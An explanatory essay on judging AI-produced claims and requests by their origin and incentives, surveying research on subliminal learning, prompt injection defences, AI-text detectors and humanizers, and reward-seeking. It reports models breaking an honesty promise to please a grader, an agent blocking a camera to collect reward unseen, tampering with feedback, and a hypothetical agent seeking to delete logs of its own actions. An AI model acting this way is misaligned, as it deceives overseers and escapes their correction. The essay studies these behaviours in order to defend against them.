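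The student in one of these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. It was then trained on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. A reviewer could read every list and find nothing about wolves, yet after training the student mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers with the default system prompt.

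Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, produced the same effect with eight kinds of data besides numbers, including lists of minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. They removed references to the teacher's favourite animal with fixed rules and then with a second AI model, GPT-4.1. In every task, some but not all of the preferences passed to the student. After training on news summaries, students of a whale-loving teacher named whales almost every time, while students of a giraffe-loving teacher showed no effect. Besides such harmless preferences, Cloud and colleagues transmitted misaligned behaviour, using a teacher's written solutions to mathematics problems.

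Testing a student model only for its teacher's trait may miss other traits it has learned. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. A developer who checks only whether a student now prefers emerald, its teacher's favourite colour, could miss a new preference for a similar shade.

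### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simple case shows why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output on some input responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η depends on the size of the step. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, take its inner product with Δ:

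Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The result can't be negative, and it is zero only if the trait doesn't change the output on that input. The subject of the input matters only through J. If the student had started from different weights, the difference between the two outputs would no longer be JΔ, and the guarantee would fail.

The theorem doesn't imply that a student will start talking about wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what happens in language models. It found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. This shift makes the model talk about cats, but it also has meaningless side effects, such as slightly different choices of number. Filtering the model's output removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects, and a student trained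 on the filtered output learns much the same shift, along with the love of cats.

Those choices of number have no particular connection with cats in a different model. Blank and colleagues measured the shifts that prompts about animals and emotions produced in Qwen and in OLMo, a model from another developer. Applying a model's own shift helped it predict text it had written under such a prompt, but applying OLMo's shifts made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This fits an earlier result from Cloud and colleagues, who found almost no effect when they trained Qwen on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

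The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it is hard to tell how often developers' ordinary training would produce it. Using a different base model isn't complete protection. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a related effect that crosses between model families and survives content filters. They recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the trained model.

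Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which origin reveals something that content doesn't. A list of numbers looks much the same whether or not the teacher model that wrote it has a preference for wolves, so for a human reader the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If someone has found a fault in that teacher, a record that identifies the teacher and its base model gives the overseer a reason to worry.

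Provenance can also help to find a fault that nobody has found yet. Egan and colleagues took datasets that one teacher model had produced for different tasks, trained a copy of the same base model on each, and compared the changes in the weights. The skills learned vary by task, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, so they looked for the most consistent change. When they greatly amplified it, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. They tested the method only on one small model and on animal preferences. The method always returns some direction in the weights, so a person has to work out whether it represents a trait. It also requires knowing which datasets came from the same teacher.

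### Permissions that depend on where text came from

Origin also matters while an agent is working. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's email as text, and may obey both. This attack is called prompt injection. A filter can look for suspicious wording, but an attacker can keep rewording the email until it gets through.

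The alternative is to decide by origin. *Flowsh* (2026) states the rule that an action is allowed only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on inputs from trusted sources. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a version of this rule by splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the emails but can't use any tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software that runs the program labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

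In the email example, the privileged model sets the plan (fetch the emails, summarise them and write to the manager) before any part of the system reads the attacker's message. The message can't add a step to this plan, but it can still put a false claim into the summary, because CaMeL controls what the agent does and doesn't check whether the emails are true.

This protection makes agents less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 professional tasks with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to plan before it has information about what the data look like.

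On a separate set of tasks that included attacks, CaMeL cut the attackers' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that GPT-5.5 users don't need the protection, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in a large test. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

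The attacks that still succeeded got through where one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration, an agent copied text from a database into its instructions to a second agent, whose job was to send messages. The second agent trusted everything in those instructions, including an attacker's request hidden in the database text. Both agents followed the rule, but the record of where the text came from was lost when it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels attached. After that, no attack succeeded, and the agents' completion rate on the professional tasks was about 3 points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

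Costa and colleagues built a similar system, FIDES, which hides text from the main model only if reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in their benchmark. With the policies switched off, FIDES still reduced usefulness by 6.3%. This doesn't show that FIDES reduces usefulness less than CaMeL does, because the models and tasks were different and the figure leaves out any useful actions that the policies would block.

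Restrictive labels also tend to spread. If an agent reads one restricted document, everything it writes afterwards may need the same restriction, and so may the work of any agent that reads what it wrote. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents, without running any language models. Restrictions spread less when more of the agents could communicate directly and when only a few agents handled sensitive tools. No arrangement prevented the spread completely, so they conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

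Deciding that a restricted text is safe often means judging its content again. FIDES sometimes avoids this by limiting the quarantined model to answers in a fixed form. If the model can return only "yes" or "no" about an email, its answer may be wrong, but it can't contain an attacker's instructions.

### Guessing the origin afterwards

CaMeL's labels are reliable because software attaches them when the text arrives. If nobody recorded the origin at the time, an overseer has to guess it from the text. Companies sell AI-text detectors for this purpose, and universities use them to look for cheating. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (August 2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

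The study used 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash revised each abstract lightly, revised it again with access to the full article, and wrote a new one from the article alone.

The detectors did well on the simplest comparison. Neither flagged any original from 2013 to 2015, while Pangram flagged about 97% of the new abstracts Gemini wrote for those papers and GPTZero about 84%. But they also flagged 38% to 80% of the light revisions, depending on the detector and the period. So an author who had the ideas, wrote the text and asked a model to polish it could easily look like one who wrote nothing.

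Karr and colleagues then ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Afterwards, the detectors flagged at most about 4% of the AI versions. For the recent papers, Pangram flagged 3.4% of the disguised AI versions and 14.9% of the untouched originals. Someone who hides their use of AI may therefore be less likely to be accused than someone who doesn't.

Nobody can tell how many of those flags on recent originals were mistakes, because some of the authors may have used AI and the researchers had no record of it. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts but 26.6% of those in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or their long words may look more like AI writing. Karr and colleagues want institutions to look at drafts, revision histories, disclosures and the author's own explanation instead of relying on a score. They tested only one humanizer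 and one rewriting model, and their "light" revisions went further than correcting grammar, so the exact rates could differ with other tools or lighter edits.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that inspecting texts for their origin will also stop being worth the cost. In Cao's model, inspection is worthwhile roughly when:

g × Δq ≥ c

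Here g is how reliably inspection distinguishes the two kinds of work, from 0 to 1, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c is the cost of inspecting one item. If Δq is $200 and c is $50, inspection pays when g is 0.5, since 0.5 × $200 is $100, but not when g is 0.1. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, g falls. Cao points out that checks based on records of how the work was produced needn't weaken in this way, since they don't depend on the two kinds of text looking different.

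### A discovery with a disputed origin

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. He said the team had shared this work with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make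 a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

Biologists can check the finding by examining the DNA sequences and testing what the enzymes do, though the enzymes' function was still unknown in early October. But studying the enzymes can't show whether Claude found them without help, because they would be the same whoever found them. To determine that, an investigator would need to know what was in Claude's training data, what instructions the agents received and what people did during the search. Anthropic holds most of that evidence.

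If the Copenhagen team had published the hash of a document describing their finding, they could later have released the document and proved that it existed on that date, without revealing the finding in the meantime. The hash would not have shown whether their work had influenced Claude. To determine that, Anthropic would need a record, made at the time, of the training data and the search, and outsiders would need some reason to believe that the record was complete.

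### Labels that make readers less careful

Even accurate information about origin can make people worse at judging content. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Some participants read that a human had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that one had helped the other. A control group saw no label. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance.

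Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. They gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with the AI label and 3.35 with the human label. The label "human with AI assistance" had almost the same effect as the human label. The sound comments averaged 3.84, with little difference between groups. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 1.4 points without a label but only about 0.5 with the human label. People who saw the "human" or "human with AI assistance" label also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which suggests that they relaxed.

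These participants could see the whole argument, so its author should not have affected how logical they found it. Overseers could reduce the problem by having reviewers record their judgement before they learn where the work came from. Its origin could then affect the final decision without affecting the first reading. But reviewers couldn't use the origin to decide what to check most closely, so important work might justify a second reading with the origin known.

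AI reviewers may be less sensitive to such labels. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings stayed largely stable across the labels. But the models weren't better judges in general. They rated sound comments about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher than fallacious ones, a smaller gap than among people who saw no label.

### Whether a language model is a source at all

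A deeper objection is that a language model has no origin of the kind people know how to assess. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a listener can judge a human speaker by their interests, reputation and track record, much as Goldman's novice does. The listener can also, at least in principle, trace a human claim to the person who first made it. A chatbot's answer draws on more texts than the model could list, and no speaker has staked a reputation on it. Any citations it gives may include invented ones, which look just like real ones.

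Kubsch thinks that readers fill this gap by imagining a speaker. They build a persona from the model's fluent, confident style and their own idea of what an expert sounds like, then trust or distrust the answer as if this persona were its source. Kubsch concludes that readers have to judge the content instead and, if they can't, should take the claim to someone who can check it or leave the question open.

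The objection is convincing about the persona, but the answer also depends on which model produced it, how that model was trained, what instructions and documents it was given, and who was running the system. An overseer can investigate all of these if someone has kept records. Subliminal learning shows that they can matter, since two student models with the same friendly manner may behave differently because different models wrote their training data.

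Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, reaches a similar view from the study of institutions. People can copy, replace or reconfigure AI agents, so an agent's own reputation is a weak basis for accountability. Törnberg proposes holding the people or organisations that operate the agents responsible, supported by records of what the agents did and which models they used. Those records would also help show when apparently separate reviewers run on the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes.

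This reply is of little use to Kubsch's student or member of the public, who sees only a chat window and no such records. It works much better for a laboratory that runs its own models and can keep records from the start. It works partly for the many organisations that rent a model from a developer. They can record their own instructions, inputs and edits, but must take the developer's word for how it trained the model.

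## What the producer gains: incentives behind a claim or a request

A developer that describes how it trained a model usually gains if people believe the description. The developer can mislead them without saying anything false, by leaving out whatever doesn't help its case. An AI system that reports on its own experiments can do the same. So an overseer needs to know what the producer stood to gain and what it was free to leave out.

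In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids false statements but doesn't require the whole truth. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. Both statements are true, and the stamp is evidence of a diamond. But with enough features to choose from, the arguer can always find some that suggest a diamond, and a buyer who took each one at face value would end up believing whatever the arguer wanted.

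Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer has learned two things, that the box has a blue stamp and that this speaker chose to mention it. He illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and is as likely to favour heads as tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How confident should a listener be that the coin favours heads? It depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

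- If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds, and the listener should be 89% confident.
- If the speaker names every flip that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the listener should be only 6% confident.
- If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, the listener should be about 59% confident, because a coin that favours tails also produces three heads in ten flips 70% of the time.

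*The Bottom Line*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, contrasts an arguer hired to defend a conclusion with a curious inquirer, who examines the evidence before writing one down. The inquirer's conclusion therefore depends on the evidence, while the arguer's shows only who paid more. That seems slightly too strong as a general rule, since some false conclusions are hard to defend even with a free choice of facts. An advocate's good case is still evidence to the extent that it would have been hard to make for a false claim.

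Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that an opponent is hiding further facts that support it, so the opponent's evidence, such as the blue stamp, still counts. Selection is most likely to mislead someone who hears about a question for the first time and from one side only, which is often an overseer's position when an AI system presents its results.

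### Ten treatments and one success

Medical researchers often call a result significant if luck alone would produce one at least as striking at most 5% of the time. Suppose a company tests ten useless treatments by this standard. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one "success" is about 40%. If the company publishes only the success, a reader can examine that trial carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

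The missing trials weaken the evidence that the success provides. Suppose a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the treatment works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the company ran only one trial, its success has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Now suppose the company ran ten trials, each of a different treatment, and at most one treatment works. At least one trial will succeed 87% of the time if one treatment works and 40% of the time if none does, so the ratio is only about 2.2.

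A reader who knows that there were ten trials can correct for them, for example by requiring each to meet a 0.5% standard, which brings the chance of any false success back to about 5%. This correction is possible only if the reader knows about all ten, which is why leading medical journals have since 2005 required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. The problem could be worse with AI agents, because an agent can try a hundred versions of an analysis with little effort. If the effect isn't real and the attempts are independent, at least one will pass the 5% standard more than 99% of the time.

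### When silence counts against the speaker

A reader who knows that something is missing can sometimes work out what it is. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed that if a seller can hide information but can't lie about it, a sufficiently sceptical buyer can force the seller to reveal everything.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and its seller can prove that quality for free. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect an average quality of 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would do better to reveal theirs. The remaining products would then average only 2, so sellers of 3s would want to reveal theirs. That would lower the average to 1.5, so sellers of 2s would reveal theirs too. Only sellers of 1s gain nothing by revealing their quality, so buyers can safely assume that a silent seller's product is a 1.

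Every step of this argument depends on assumptions that may not hold. Buyers have to be able to verify what the seller reveals, and revealing it has to cost the seller nothing. Buyers also have to know which way the seller wants to push them, know that the seller has the information, and draw the sceptical conclusion if the seller hides it.

The process stops early if some sellers have nothing to report. Suppose half of them don't know their product's quality and can't prove that they don't know. Sellers who know they have 3s, 4s or 5s will still reveal it, but those with 1s and 2s can now hide among the sellers who don't know. Buyers should expect products whose sellers stay silent to average about 2.6, so a seller with a 1 does much better by keeping quiet.

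People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players who received no information guessed too generously about what the other player was hiding, so players with bad news gained by withholding it.

An overseer can use Milgrom's result by creating the conditions it requires. If a developer publishes scores on four of six standard safety tests, a reader who doesn't know whether it ran the other two can't infer much from the missing scores. If the rules require all six, the reader can assume that the missing scores are bad. Similarly, an overseer who decides in advance what an AI system's report must contain will learn more from a gap in it.

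### Who paid for the study

Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, describes "strategic expertise contexts", in which an expert and a listener both know that the expert knows more, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. A patient can be in this position with a doctor, or a customer with a mechanic. Guerrero thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to such cases because their standard example of testimony is a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anyone. He argues that an expert is more likely to know the truth, but that the listener is less able to notice when the expert isn't telling it.

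Drug research provides some of the best evidence of how much interests matter. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Of the reports funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The sample was small (24 reports funded by nonprofits and 20 by companies), so the 5% is a single report.

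Much larger collections of evidence show the same pattern, though the difference is smaller. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a systematic review for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results about how well a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

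The industry-funded studies were no worse than the others by the usual measures of quality, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. So checking those measures wouldn't have revealed the reason for the difference. A company can choose a weak rival drug for comparison or leave bad results unpublished, and the published trial can still look well run. But part of the difference could be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

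### What counts as an incentive for an AI model

A drug company gains money from a favourable study. An AI model has no salary, and usually nobody rewards it for an answer it gives to a customer, so the nearest equivalent to an incentive is what its training rewarded. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) compares two ways an employer can get a worker to do what the employer wants. The employer can offer a contract that pays the worker for doing it, or train the worker in a few controlled situations and hope that the worker's own preferences change in a way that carries over to other situations. The paper treats AI training as the second approach.

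An overseer asks what a producer under contract will get, but for a trained model has to ask what earned a high score during training. Suppose a coding model reports that its program works. If the model was scored by running hidden tests, a false report gained it nothing. If it was scored only on the report, a false report did as well as a true one. The same report is therefore better evidence from a model scored with hidden tests than from one scored only on its reports.

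Training can lead to both reward hacking and reward-seeking, which are easy to confuse. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that lead to high reward. Reward-seeking is reasoning about what would lead to high reward and acting on it. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a program playing a video game learned to steer a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The program wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. By contrast, a model that considers cheating on a test but does the work properly because a grader would probably catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking. Its good behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to notice.

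### Do models side with the grader?

Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model work, because when a grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to please the developer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

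They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For the other, they described the reverse. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is:

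gap = logit R(grader likes double, users like single) − logit R(grader likes single, users like double)

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which allows fair comparisons when one habit is already very common. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows the users.

The researchers needed two opposed preferences because an earlier version, with only one preference in the documents, couldn't show whom a model was trying to please. In that version, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised it as one, and submitted the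 code that users would like.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, although the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

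In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership prefers honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the opposite. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The odds of breaking the promise differed by a factor of about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one.

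The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. This suggests that when an overseer sees such a model behave honestly in a test, the honesty may reflect only the model's guess about what the test rewards.

Deliberately training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Versions of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

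These results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, and they may not apply to every model trained in a similar way. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training differed from o3's in many ways, so it casts little doubt on the o3 results, but it counts against assuming that this kind of training always produces a reward-seeker.

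### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test explanations that they have mostly argued about in words. The team checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

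*Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model to show why this might happen. An AI model can learn a separate habit for each training task, such as a trick for sorting problems, without reasoning about reward. Such a habit helps little on other tasks. Working out what the grader will check could help on all of them, so each new task gives the model more practice at it. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking can prevail over the separate habits even if it was very rare at the start.

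This result holds only if reward-seeking either gives the model some advantage early on or improves quickly, and also carries over between tasks at least about as well as the separate habits do. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on small language models to measure these quantities. If the prediction is right, an overseer should worry more about reward-seeking in a model trained on thousands of kinds of task than in one trained on a few.

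### When the producer asks for something

An overseer also has to judge requests for money, information or permission. Granting a request gives the requester something to use, so the overseer needs to consider more than whether the stated reason is true. It helps to ask four questions in this order: what would the action permit, who gains if the stated reason is false, would the request look the same in that case, and how can the overseer confirm the reason through a channel that the requester didn't supply?

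Phishing is a good example because phishers have become so skilled. To get money, passwords or access, a phisher poses as someone the reader trusts. Bad grammar used to give many of these messages away. The University of Minnesota's *AI Phishing* describes emails AI can now produce, such as one in a boss's exact tone that mentions a recent project and uses the reader's office nickname. Suppose an email like this asks an employee to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account by five o'clock.

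The employee should first ignore the stated reason and consider what the action would allow. Paying would give the money to whoever controls the account, and the company might never get it back. If the email had only asked to move a meeting by half an hour, the employee could agree without further thought.

If the story about the new account is false, whoever sent the email gains the whole payment, so some people have a good reason to send exactly this message. By contrast, few people would gain much from a false reminder about a fire drill.

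The nickname and the project details are weak evidence that the email is real, even if they convince the employee. An attacker can collect such details from social media and company websites, and AI can imitate the boss's style. A fake would therefore look much the same as a real email, so the likelihood ratio of a convincing style is close to 1. The deadline may even be evidence that the email is fake, because a fraudster has more reason than a boss to prevent a delay.

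The employee's remaining option is to confirm the request by calling the boss on a number they already had. The University of Minnesota warns never to use contact details from the suspicious message, since the attacker would have chosen them. Likewise, if a caller who sounds like a nephew asks for bail money, the safe response is to hang up and dial the nephew's usual number.

A two-minute phone call to check such an email is worth making. If one in 200 is fake and the invoice is for $40,000, paying without calling loses $200 per email on average.

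The same questions apply to an AI agent. Suppose an agent asks an administrator for permission to delete old log files because the disk is nearly full. The permission would also let it delete the record of its own actions. An agent that had misbehaved would gain from this, and could write the same request as one that had not. The administrator can check disk usage on a separate monitoring system instead of relying on the agent's figures.

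Even if the disk is full, the administrator can move the logs to another disk instead of granting the permission. That solves the stated problem without giving the agent any new power. If the agent then asks for the permission again, the full disk can't be the reason. This approach seems a better general policy than trying to guess the agent's motive, because an agent with a bad motive can still give a true reason.

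### Approval that the producer can't influence

Developers can also try to remove the incentive to mislead. Some designs reward reporters when their reports agree with one another. Two other designs change how a model earns approval during training, so that it can't raise its own score by interfering with the judge or by preparing an easy success for later.

Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the first of these in 2020, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves 1 point, or tamper with the scoring system, which deserves none but adds 10 points to whatever score the agent receives. Under ordinary training, working earns 1 point and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

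Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action while the overseer scores another, which the agent's current policy has picked independently. If the agent tampers, the score is 11 when the overseer is scoring "work" and 10 when it is scoring "tamper". Tampering adds the same amount to both scores, so "work" still scores higher.

In general, let a be the action taken, b the action scored, A(b) the approval that b deserves and C(a) the error that a causes. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action, and training adjusts it in proportion to the score. The average adjustment is:

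E[(A(b) + C(a)) ∇log π(b)] = E[A(b) ∇log π(b)] + E[C(a)] × E[∇log π(b)]

The right-hand side can separate a from b because the agent chooses them independently. The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. The error therefore cancels out on average, however large it is.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the agent's feedback passed through blocks that the agent could push. Agents with standard training learned to push the blocks and corrupt their feedback, whereas agents with decoupled approval learned to do the task. The drawback is that someone has to judge actions the agent didn't take by their likely long-term value. The random errors also make learning noisier. The argument fails if tampering can favour particular actions, for example by changing the scoring system so that only tampering scores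 highly.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", deals with plans that take several steps. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether it seems a good step towards the goal. In symbols, if rₜ is the reward at step t and aₜ the overseer's approval, the two methods train the action at step t on:

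ordinary: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA: rₜ + aₜ

In one experiment in the MONA paper, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward if it passed those tests. If programs passed easy tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 60%, ordinary training would favour easy tests. Under MONA, whether the program later passes doesn't affect the reward for writing the tests. An overseer scores the tests on their own merits, perhaps 0.9 for thorough ones and 0.2 for easy ones, so training favours thorough tests.

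In the experiment, the model learned to write tests that were too easy under ordinary training but not under MONA. In a simple grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera so that it could collect extra reward unseen, and MONA prevented this too. The overseers didn't have to recognise the cheating in either case.

MONA prevents good surprises as well as bad ones. If an early step is valuable for reasons the overseer can't foresee, the model won't learn it through MONA, so its long-term planning can be little better than the overseer's. The overseer can't solve this by waiting to see how a plan turns out before approving its first step, since that would bring back the incentive to manipulate the outcome. MONA also leaves optimisation pressure on each step, so a model can still produce a single answer that fools the judge.

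Both designs help someone who reads the work later. Training with MONA does not reward a model for making its own tests easy, so an overseer who knows a model was trained this way can treat a pass on those tests as better evidence. But the model may still have learned something other than what training rewarded.

### Motives that the reward doesn't reveal

A model can learn a goal that differs from its reward if the two were correlated in training. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem across more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that researchers still lack a principled account of how an agent's training history determines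 what it will pursue in a new environment.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how training can spread a trait that it never rewarded. They use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score that each answer gets for the trait stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by:

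ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.1 and of each other answer by 0.9. The share that agree rises from 50% to 55%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05. Training may have rewarded only correct answers, but if users were usually right, agreement would have spread too.

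Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small version of Qwen, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The equation closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. An overseer who knew only the reward would have no reason to expect the model's deference to suggestions to change. To predict the change, the overseer would also need to know how often the suggestions in training were right.

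Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally. According to the essay, it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise, and some training techniques could help well-intentioned motives score almost as highly.

There is some evidence that some models consider more than the immediate reward. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that this model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about whether an action would make similar actions more likely after further training. In their examples, the goals GLM-5.3 seemed to protect matched its developer's intentions. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, and so keep those goals while building an excellent record of rewards.

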